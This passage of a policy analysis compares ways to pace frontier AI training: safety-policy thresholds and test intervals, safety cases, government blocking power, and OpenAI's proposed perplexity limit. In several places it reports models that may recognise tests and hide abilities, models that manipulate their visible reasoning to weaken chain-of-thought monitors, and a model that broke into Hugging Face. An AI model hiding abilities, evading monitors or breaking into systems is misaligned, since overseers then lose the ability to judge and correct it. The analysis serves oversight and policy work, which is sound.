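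The policies are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but Anthropic and OpenAI address this requirement in separate documents, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

### Thresholds, warnings and margins

Most of the policies start from capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model dangerous without extra protection. For example, the first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) lists the ability to carry out opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations with no human help.

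A company that tests only for a dangerous ability might detect it too late, so companies also set a warning threshold, an easier set of tasks that a model should be able to do some time before it becomes dangerous. The distance between the two thresholds is the margin, which companies have usually measured in effective compute (FLOP adjusted for better algorithms). Google wanted to be confident that a model would trigger the warning before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the dangerous ability.

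After a warning, Google would work out how close the model was and prepare protections, such as tighter security for the weights and filters against misuse. If the protections weren't ready in time, it would pause further development or deployment, or take other steps such as more precise tests. Continuing therefore depended on the protections matching the model's abilities, as judged by Google itself.

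A margin works only if it is at least as wide as the model's growth between two tests. In the worst case, a model narrowly fails to trigger the warning at one test and then grows by a full interval before the next. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a sixfold margin and called for a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so such a model would reach the next test with two-thirds of the effective compute it needed to become dangerous. Google also had a sixfold margin but planned to test only after every sixfold increase, so such a model would be about to become dangerous at the next test, leaving no time to prepare.

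### A margin that is too thin

Suppose a developer is training a large general-purpose model under an exemption, on a cluster that sustains 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Its algorithms don't change during the run, so effective compute and FLOP are the same. The model will be able to carry out serious cyberattacks after 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, although nobody knows this. The developer tests the model at every fourfold increase in compute, at 10²⁵, 4 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

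With a sixfold margin, any model above 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP triggers the warning. The first test finds nothing, and the second triggers the warning with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP still to go (about nine days of training on this cluster).

With a twofold margin, the warning starts only at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the second test also finds nothing. The developer continues training, and the model becomes dangerous nine days after that test. The third test reveals this after another four and a half days of training.

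Poor testing methods can shrink a developer's margin unintentionally. A poorly tested model may score only as well as a properly tested model trained with a third of the compute. The warning then goes off at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁵, which cuts the margin from sixfold to twofold.

Post-training can also use up the margin. From October 2024, Anthropic's rule called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical forum post about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), interprets the fourfold limit as excluding post-training. On that reading, a model could grow 3.9-fold in pretraining and gain almost six months of improvements without reaching either limit. If the improvements were worth a doubling of effective compute, the model's effective compute would have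 grown 7.8-fold since its last full assessment, more than the old sixfold margin.

Even Anthropic's original numbers leave little time on a fast cluster. In the worst case described above, the model already has two-thirds of the training it needs to become dangerous when the warning goes off. The remaining third is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in this example, which the cluster completes in under five days. If training continued during a week-long test, the model would become dangerous before the result arrived.

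### How the intervals changed

OpenAI set the shortest interval. In its first framework, from December 2023, it promised tests at every doubling of effective compute during training. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by thezvi, quotes the passage. As a run grows from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, OpenAI's rule requires six tests, Anthropic's fourfold rule requires three, and Google's sixfold rule requires two. The table compares the first rules with the latest ones.

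| Company | First rule | Latest rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Every doubling of effective compute during training (December 2023) | Frequent automated tests, with occasional "deep dives" by experts (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | Every fourfold increase, and every three months for post-training (September 2023) | A published report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some models (July 2026) |
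| Google | Every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning (May 2024) | An assessment before a new model's first external release, with lighter checks on later versions (April 2026) |

Anthropic loosened its rule first, extending the interval for post-training to six months in October 2024. It did so because testing every three months had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones and better methods, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic (2026) also noted on its page of policy updates that one round of tests had finished three days late and that the delay had improved the tests.

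At the same time it dropped the sixfold margin, because the science of testing was not advanced enough to predict confidently how much margin was needed. The tests in one area had never been designed to establish that margin. Dropping a number that nobody could justify was fair, but the fourfold interval had made sense only in relation to the margin, and without one nobody could tell whether the interval was short enough.

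Anthropic's safety policy no longer has a test interval based on compute. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version of 8 July requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers released models and some that Anthropic uses internally. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Two consecutive reports could omit a model that is still training and not yet in use.

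The conditions for delaying development are also narrower. Anthropic would delay a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace its researchers or double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it would wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained or until it no longer believed it had the lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong protections, it would wait until it matched them. It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Anthropic justifies these limits by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

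That reason mostly disappears under a training moratorium, because an exempted developer's rivals would be legally barred from training, at least in countries that had joined it. A regulator should therefore be cautious about copying the 2026 version. The 2023 version, which includes tests during a training run, is closer to what an exemption needs.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has no fixed evaluation interval either. Google assesses a new model before its first external release. For later versions, it examines saved checkpoints at the end of post-training runs and repeats the full assessment if the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier judgement. It may test more often, or move its warning thresholds, if progress makes the margin look inadequate.

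Google may also raise a warning threshold that a model has just reached, if it decides that the model is still far from the dangerous ability. A company needs that freedom while it learns to calibrate its tests, but an exemption holder shouldn't have it, because the holder could raise the threshold whenever a model reached it.

The framework also requires protections against misuse for external release but not for further training. It requires weight security for both, but Google may judge its security adequate because it matches that of other companies with similar models. The 2024 version had at least named a hold on development as one possible response.

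### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A rule that counts effective compute during training would miss such improvements. OpenAI therefore built automated tests that it could run frequently, and kept slower expert studies to check that the automated tests were measuring the right things.

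OpenAI's framework has the strictest rule about development. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards while it is still in development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing, might have reached that level in cybersecurity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). After more tests, OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

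This is the clearest case so far of a test result slowing a company's training. It is weaker evidence that a policy can slow training on its own, because the pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny. OpenAI also decided for itself when the pause would end. It has since been rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because the framework no longer suits the models OpenAI is building.

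Meanwhile it has made continuous monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. This adds about 20 per cent to the compute used, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A compute budget should leave out this extra compute for the same reason it should leave out tests.

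Monitoring covers nearly all the time between tests, but it checks for bad behaviour rather than dangerous ability. A model may have a dangerous ability for weeks before it does anything a classifier would flag, so monitoring can't replace the tests.

### How far the tests can be trusted

OpenAI decided how much protection the model that broke into Hugging Face needed from an estimate of the model's abilities. The estimate was too low, so OpenAI was not monitoring the model. This is a real case of the thin margin in the worked example.

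Weak testing methods are one source of such errors. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. A staff member clarified in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the tests had missed a significant amount of ability, but the models were so far from the thresholds that it didn't matter. Models have come much closer to the thresholds since then, so the same mistake would now be more serious. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's 2025 framework treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

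Tests also become too easy when models get nearly every question right. A stronger model then can't score much higher, and the test no longer shows how close either model is to being dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its case for safety would not rest on those judgements alone.

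The threshold has been hard to define, and Anthropic has revised its wording twice since the February rewrite, in April and July. One part now requires AI to double the rate of progress. If a year normally brings threefold more compute and threefold better algorithms, effective compute grows ninefold, and a doubled rate would mean 81-fold growth. If AI sped up research enormously but other sources of progress stopped, so that total growth stayed ninefold, that would not meet this part of the threshold under the July wording. The wording is defensible because Anthropic wants to catch the start of runaway acceleration, but a regulator who cared about what the model could do would want a different one.

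A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, either by hiding an ability or by acting more carefully. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes. It also warns that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. A warning threshold assumes that easier abilities appear well before dangerous ones, so a sudden change could make even a wide margin inadequate. Anthropic still thinks strong hidden abilities are unlikely, but the limitations deserve to be taken seriously because a company has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of its own tests.

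Outside evaluators could catch some of these errors if they had enough time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days with its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment on a Risk Report within 30 days. That is a reasonable time to read a document, but the report is the company's own account of its tests, and the policy does not promise reviewers time with the model. The policy requires the review only when a highly capable model is involved and the public version of the report leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

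A newer arrangement puts evaluators inside the company. Staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce have begun working at OpenAI under rules that cover access, disputes and conflicts of interest, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Anthropic has also started working with embedded evaluators. This may matter more for a training exemption than a longer testing period, since evaluators on site could test saved checkpoints throughout the run instead of waiting for the finished model.

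### Westover's case against relying on safety cases

Because fixed tests go out of date, companies have moved towards safety cases. Google requires one before externally releasing a model that has reached a critical level. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't cause a catastrophe, and it no longer lists the controls that each future level of ability will need.

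*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 30 November 2026) argues against using safety cases to control the pace of AI. Westover, a member of the AI Futures Project, describes a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if they aren't convinced. He thinks this would stop companies too late, and that nobody can yet write a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous.

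To argue the first point, Westover imagines a magic box that always shows correctly whether deploying a given model would cause direct harm. Even then, he thinks, it would be a mistake to let companies go at full speed until the box showed that a model was harmful. A company close to a dangerous model would already have algorithms worth stealing, and its security might be poor. It would be like driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Other countries would also find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now shows that it is serious.

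He also worries about the incentives that any evaluation checkpoint creates. If a bad result halts development, a company has a reason not to run its model on tasks where the model might do something alarming, such as hacking tests. The regulator would then see fewer warnings because the developer was no longer testing for them.

His second point is about judgement under pressure. Without a mature science of risk assessment, auditors would have to rely on opinions that others could easily dispute, while companies and investors pressed them to approve. Westover expects dangerous models to get through with an official stamp on them. Auditors might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. (He concedes the opposite risk too, that the system might hold a model back for too long and let an adversary get ahead.)

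He would restrict AI research first, for example by barring companies from doing it with any model less than six months old, or by capping the compute they use for it at a tenth of the end-of-2026 level. Meanwhile, governments would seek an international ban, and researchers would develop a better science of risk.

### What the defenders can answer

Anthropic's policy gives the main reason for using safety cases, which is that nobody can yet list in advance the tests and protections a frontier model will need. A developer making a safety case instead has to address whatever its model turns out to be able to do. Anthropic admits that people may disagree about how strong an argument is, and thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are good enough.

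Early cases can also be fairly simple. If a model plainly can't do serious harm, the developer only has to show that. Westover's claim that nobody can write a convincing case is about models that are already capable enough to be dangerous. It applies fully to a general assistant that has set off a warning, but not to an exempted protein model that can't write working software.

The rules that Westover prefers, such as a six-month lag or a cap on compute, are harder to manipulate because they need no judgement about risk. For the same reason, they can't be used to determine when it is safe to lift them, and Westover's own plan depends on a better science of risk assessment for that. Defenders can reply that people will learn to judge safety cases through practice, and that it is better to start with modest models than to have the first decision concern a dangerous one. This is a good reply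 if the early decisions are allowed to go against the developer, since auditors who approve everything will learn little about judging risk.

The two sides may be moving closer. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic accepted in a 19 October roadmap that rules against deploying dangerous models may need to be paired with measures on the speed of research, and that it plans a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

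A moratorium with exemptions would answer Westover's first objection better than the system he criticises. A general limit would already apply, and a safety case would decide only how far one developer could exceed it. His second objection would remain, because a half-finished run would put officials under the same pressure as a half-built nuclear plant. Requiring the run to stop unless the safety case succeeds would help, as an expiry date does for reactors.

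### Amodei's power to block

Amodei wants governments to have the power to stop training, which is different from making developers prove their case. By June 2026 he had called for a power to block dangerous systems, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* (Wheatley, 2026). The export controls on Anthropic's own models followed two days after that report.

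His November essay is more specific about procedure. He thinks governments should be able to block commercial releases, and also training and deployment inside companies, if these pose an unacceptable risk to the public. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he wants the decisions to go through "a well-defined administrative process" so that officials can't make arbitrary judgements in secret. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science is so immature. He would still rather have the government make them than leave companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

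A defined process can at least settle who decides, how quickly, and what the developer is told. The FDA's clinical hold process does this, and requires the agency to give its reasons in writing within 30 days. An emergency order to stop AI training could work the same way, with a much shorter deadline for the reasons. The developer could appeal, but couldn't continue the run in the meantime.

The power to block puts the burden on the government to notice a danger and establish that it is unacceptable, whereas under a safety case, uncertainty counts against the developer. Amodei would also require companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, so officials would have an assessment to act on at those two points. The model could change a great deal between them if the run lasts for months. An exemption would therefore have to add tests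 during the run, spaced closely enough that the model's capabilities could not exceed the safety margin before the next test.

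## OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity

A developer can't continuously test a model for dangerous abilities, but throughout pretraining it does measure the model's perplexity, which shows how well the model predicts text. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to go past a stated perplexity level until people could understand and monitor AI models better. It is the most concrete proposal of 2026 for stopping development at a measured point and stating the condition for resuming.

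### What perplexity measures

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose a model gave four successive tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, without the minus signs, are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30. Their average, 1.15, is the cross-entropy loss, which pretraining is meant to reduce. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, as Raschka explains, so in this example it is e^1.15, or about 3.2. The model's uncertainty is roughly that of a choice among three equally likely tokens.

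A better model might give the same four tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, for a loss of 0.73 and a perplexity of 2.1. Lower perplexity is better, so a company crosses a perplexity limit when its model's perplexity falls below it. Researchers measure perplexity on text that the model has not trained on, because a model can memorise its training text.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor on huge amounts of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent, because a program that can guess most of a text only has to store the parts it guesses wrong. A model needs some understanding of what the earlier lines of a proof or computer program do to guess the next one.

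### The published curve and the proposed limit

OpenAI measures loss on a set of its own source code. The table gives the figures that Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, took from Pachocki's post, and the perplexity calculated from each, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity (loss) | Perplexity | What Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
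| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Large gains in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| Not reached yet | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, of a kind he can't predict |

A loss of 0.69 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of one half. Nothing special has to happen at that loss. Pachocki picked the window by extrapolating from recent progress, and he thinks nobody may be testing yet for the abilities that will appear in it.

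The curve was nearly flat for a long time. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, and that the steep fall began with GPT-5.3. As a crude extrapolation, if the loss fell from about 0.91 to 0.76 in roughly a year, the same pace would take it to 0.70 in about five more months. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of held-out text.

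Pachocki prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks because benchmarks soon become too easy, whereas the loss has remained the same measure for years. He sees the matter as urgent because, soon after OpenAI's staff switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematics problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread. He thinks AI research could start advancing this quickly as early as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

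He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity "and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. A second limit, with its own milestone, would follow.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. OpenAI tries not to train that working directly, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it, and a monitor can read it. Pachocki (2026) reports in the September essay *An Alien Mind* that this method is getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise, and they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining has also made them much smarter when they write down no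 reasoning.

This last problem is a good argument for limiting perplexity. As the loss falls, a model can do more of its thinking without producing text that a monitor can read. Until someone builds a replacement for today's monitors, a limit on how low the loss can go would hold back one of the things making them obsolete.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took the idea further in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Later ones could be looser as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes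 that they don't say where the first threshold should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

A limit relative to human ability also requires a way to place people on the scale. Perplexity doesn't provide one, so someone would have to decide which loss corresponds to "too far beyond us". Altman and Brockman leave that decision to society.

### Loss per token and loss per byte

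Companies cut text into tokens differently. In the forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its models' perplexity per token. Comparing perplexity per token without adjusting for this would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit than they are.

Converting to loss per byte fixes this, because a file has the same number of bytes whichever company reads it. A byte is a unit of storage that normally holds one letter of English or one character of code. In the imaginary example below, two companies measure their models on the same 1,000 bytes of code.

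| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 325 |
| Loss per token | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Total loss | 190 | 201.5 |
| Loss per byte | 0.190 | 0.202 |

Under a limit of 0.70 per token, Company B would have to stop and Company A could continue, although Company A has the better model. The total loss depends only on the probability that a model gives to the whole text, so cutting the text into smaller pieces doesn't by itself lower it. If regulators converted Company A's limit of 0.70 per token to bytes, it would become 0.175 per byte, which is 0.54 per token for Company B, and neither company has reached this limit.

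Several OpenAI employees answered that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment wasn't hard. They are right that the arithmetic is easy. Davidmanheim also complains that a good-faith proposal shouldn't leave competitors to explain why the rule needs changing to be fair. A regulator could avoid this dispute by defining the limit per byte from the start. Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* had already introduced a measure that controls for the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed its own tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so even a single company's curve may need correcting.

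The companies would also have to use the same text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could put together a shared set fairly easily. It would have to keep the set secret, because a developer near a perplexity limit would want to score badly and could train its model to do poorly specifically on those texts.

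Ord also worries that recent models train more on code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured 19 models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, and found that the choice of text hardly changed his main result. Results from individual sets of text agreed less well with one another, so a shared test should probably mix several.

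### Progress that the loss doesn't register

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of his own measure. The loss is hard to compare across companies, it doesn't indicate what tasks a model can do, it doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

The missing improvements are the most serious of these. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December with a comparison between loss and Anthropic's own index of general ability. Kaplan is the company's chief science officer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his reply, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

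| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss, but o3 is 22 points ahead of GPT-4o because OpenAI had trained it with far more reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

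Ivanov tried to measure how much this matters over time. He used a linear regression to predict a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and the loss of its pretrained version, adjusted for the tokeniser. The models had published weights and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. With the loss held fixed, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best models with published weights improved by 13.3 points a year over about the same period, so a perplexity limit wouldn't affect about 52 per cent of the gains, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent.

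If that carried over to the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it carries over. Companies under a limit would move effort into post-training, which would make the remaining progress faster than he estimates. On the other hand, some of the models he studied may have learned from the outputs of stronger ones, and if every company stopped at the same loss, there would be fewer stronger models to learn from.

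Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That AI could probably then build smarter models despite the limit. They conclude that a lasting slowdown also needs other restrictions.

The unknown lower bound is a smaller problem. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.60, the step from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, but an equal step from 0.70 to 0.62 would remove four-fifths of it. Evenly spaced limits could therefore allow bigger and bigger jumps. Larsen and colleagues aren't very worried about this, because they think companies should slow down now, whatever the lower bound is.

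### Reinforcement learning as the way round

Kaplan's most important objection is that if the limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that don't do what people intend. A badly built training environment can reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply.

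This is a stronger claim than the one about missing progress. A limit that slows only half of development would still be useful, but it might be worse than no limit if it makes the other half more dangerous. The size of this effect depends on whether companies would have done the extra reinforcement learning anyway. They already spend heavily on it, which suggests that the shift would be moderate. But a company that can't use its chips for a larger pretraining run will want to use them for something else, which could be more reinforcement learning.

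The obvious fix is to limit the finished model too. Kaplan would track general ability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and he thinks these measures would fit with the waiting period Amodei proposed. Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" could include all of them, so the two companies disagree less than their essays might suggest. But this fix brings back the problem Pachocki wanted to avoid, because an ability index needs new tests whenever models master the old ones.

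Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve, going back to the first Claude in 2023. Each company measures loss with its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model has a much lower loss than Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, and is clearly more capable. A regulator who measured only released models would have missed this improvement.

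### Raising the number without weakening the model

Developers normally want the loss to be low, but under a limit they would want the measured loss to be high. A model that never produces the letter Z gives a probability of zero to every token containing one, so its loss is infinite the first time a Z appears, yet it could be extremely capable. Larsen and colleagues use this example and expect that subtler versions exist.

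A developer could change its model to multiply every probability by 0.95 and spread the remaining 5 per cent evenly over the whole vocabulary. This would raise the loss by about 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.95 is about −0.05. A model with a true loss of 0.66 would then have a measured loss of 0.71 and appear not to have reached the window, although its most likely next token would be the same as before in practically every case.

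An auditor who read the code would catch that. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors examine the pretraining code and data, and possibly train the model a little further to reveal any ability the company had hidden. They are less sure about honest changes that look like cheating, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in blanks, which might worsen its loss on the old test for reasons unrelated to the limit. Kaplan also thinks companies could raise the perplexity with almost no downside by adjusting the training set-up. Davidmanheim concedes that deliberately sabotaging the test would be easy, but thinks most other measures are easier to game.

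### Unused progress behind the limit

A company that has reached the limit can keep looking for better training methods, but it can't use them in a larger pretraining run. If the limit stays in place for a year while algorithms improve threefold, the first run after it ends would get three times the effective compute from the same chips. If the company had also quadrupled its chips, the run would get twelve times the effective compute. A company that broke the rules, or a foreign competitor that stole the methods, could make the same jump early.

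Pachocki's version would store up slightly less progress than a limit on all abilities, because post-training could continue. Larsen and colleagues add that almost every way to slow AI down has a similar flaw. If companies have to move chips from research to customers, they can move them back later. If they have to wait before using a new model, a better model is ready when the wait ends. Larsen and colleagues argue that the delay is harmful only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time did good, and that governments can avoid a burst by loosening the limit gradually.

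They still favour the proposal as it stands, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect auditors to notice the worst gaming and companies to improve the standard over time. Their main reservation is that they prefer other measures, and they would support this one more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining algorithms. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the forum post about tokenisers, calls limits on a model's ability a fundamentally bad way to slow down and perplexity a bad way to set those limits. He would rather cap the compute that companies use for research.

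### What an exemption could borrow

A training exemption could end when the model reaches a certain loss per byte. Unlike a compute budget, this limit wouldn't get looser as algorithms improved, because a developer with better methods would reach it after fewer FLOP. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, often far less. Salvador's licensing scheme, which starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, would not have required a licence for most of them.

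Loss is also easy to measure during a run, because the developer already calculates it continuously. The developer can forecast fairly well when the model will reach a given loss, so it would know roughly how much training it had been promised. An inspector could confirm the figure by running a saved checkpoint on a secret text, without having to elicit the model's abilities.

For the drug company, the limit might work best on text unrelated to its project. A protein model doesn't need to predict novels or computer code well. If the company slipped general text into the training data, the model's loss on ordinary writing would fall. The regulator could set the limit at the score of a small model that anyone can download, and stop the run if the protein model scored better. A developer of general models would need a separate limit on the capabilities added by post-training, such as one based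 on the tests in companies' safety policies.

The second thing to borrow is a named condition for going past the limit. Under the proposal, a company that reaches the limit stays there by default, which makes the limit a hold point. Unlike a safety case, the milestone concerns a tool for monitoring models in general, and people can agree on it before they know what the next model will be like. But the milestone, "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors", is too vague to settle a dispute. A usable version might require a monitor to catch at least 95 of 100 acts of sabotage planted by outside testers, with few false alarms, on a model at the limit. The rule would also have to settle whether one company's success lifts the limit for all of them. For an exemption, it would be safer to lift it only for that company, since a monitor that works on one developer's model may not work on another's.

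Nobody may be able to meet the condition. Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or soon will. Under a moratorium this would matter less than he fears, because a run that never resumes leaves the world as it was under the halt. Never resuming would be expensive for the developer, though, so it should know the condition before it buys the chips.

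Somebody also has to decide whether the condition is met. Pachocki doesn't say who in November, although his September essay suggests that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety standards for continued development. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the evaluators embedded at the company are to have access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Evaluators with that access could check the loss and look for the tricks described above. But their planned tasks are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the company's figures, so they may not have the power to refuse to lift a limit. An exemption would have to give that power to the regulator and let the evaluators report to it directly.

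## One training run under each measure

Following one training run through all three measures shows how they differ. The run is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose a developer with a training exemption has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of an Nvidia H100. The chips reach 40 per cent of that peak. Together they perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

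which is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day and 3.1 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. The ban in MIRI's treaty draft begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, and this cluster would pass that figure in about seven hours.

The regulator could let the developer train for 90 days or until it has used 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, limits the run would reach at the same time if it goes to plan. Or it could require a test when the model's effective compute reaches 4 × 10²⁵, 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 6.4 × 10²⁶, and make the developer pause at each point until officials approve the result. The tests are a factor of four apart, as in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Effective compute adjusts FLOP for improvements in algorithms after the day the regulator grants the exemption, so the two are equal under the original plan.

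### The day each limit arrives

The table gives the day the developer reaches each limit, first under the original plan and then with one thing changed. It leaves out time spent waiting for test results.

| Run | Calendar limit | Compute budget | Test at 4 × 10²⁵ | Test at 1.6 × 10²⁶ | Test at 6.4 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 90 | 90 | 12 | 46 | 185 |
| Twice the chips | 90 | 45 | 6 | 23 | 93 |
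| Algorithms three times as efficient | 90 | 90 | 4 | 15 | 62 |
| Chips out of action from day 20 to day 50 | 90 | 120 | 12 | 76 | 215 |
| Second half of the run spent on post-training, all FLOP counted | 90 | 90 | 12 | 46 | 185 |
| The same, with only pretraining counted | 90 | Never | 12 | Never | Never |

The measures aren't equivalent, even under the original plan. If the regulator relied on tests alone, a developer that passed the day 46 test could continue training until day 185 and use twice the planned FLOP.

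An exemption can become more or less generous even if its date or FLOP figure stays the same. The next table shows how each change affects the capability of the model the developer can train before reaching a limit.

| Change | Calendar limit | Compute budget | Evaluation checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the chips | Loosens | Unaffected | Unaffected, with half as long between tests |
| Better algorithms | Loosens | Loosens | Unaffected if someone measures the gain correctly |
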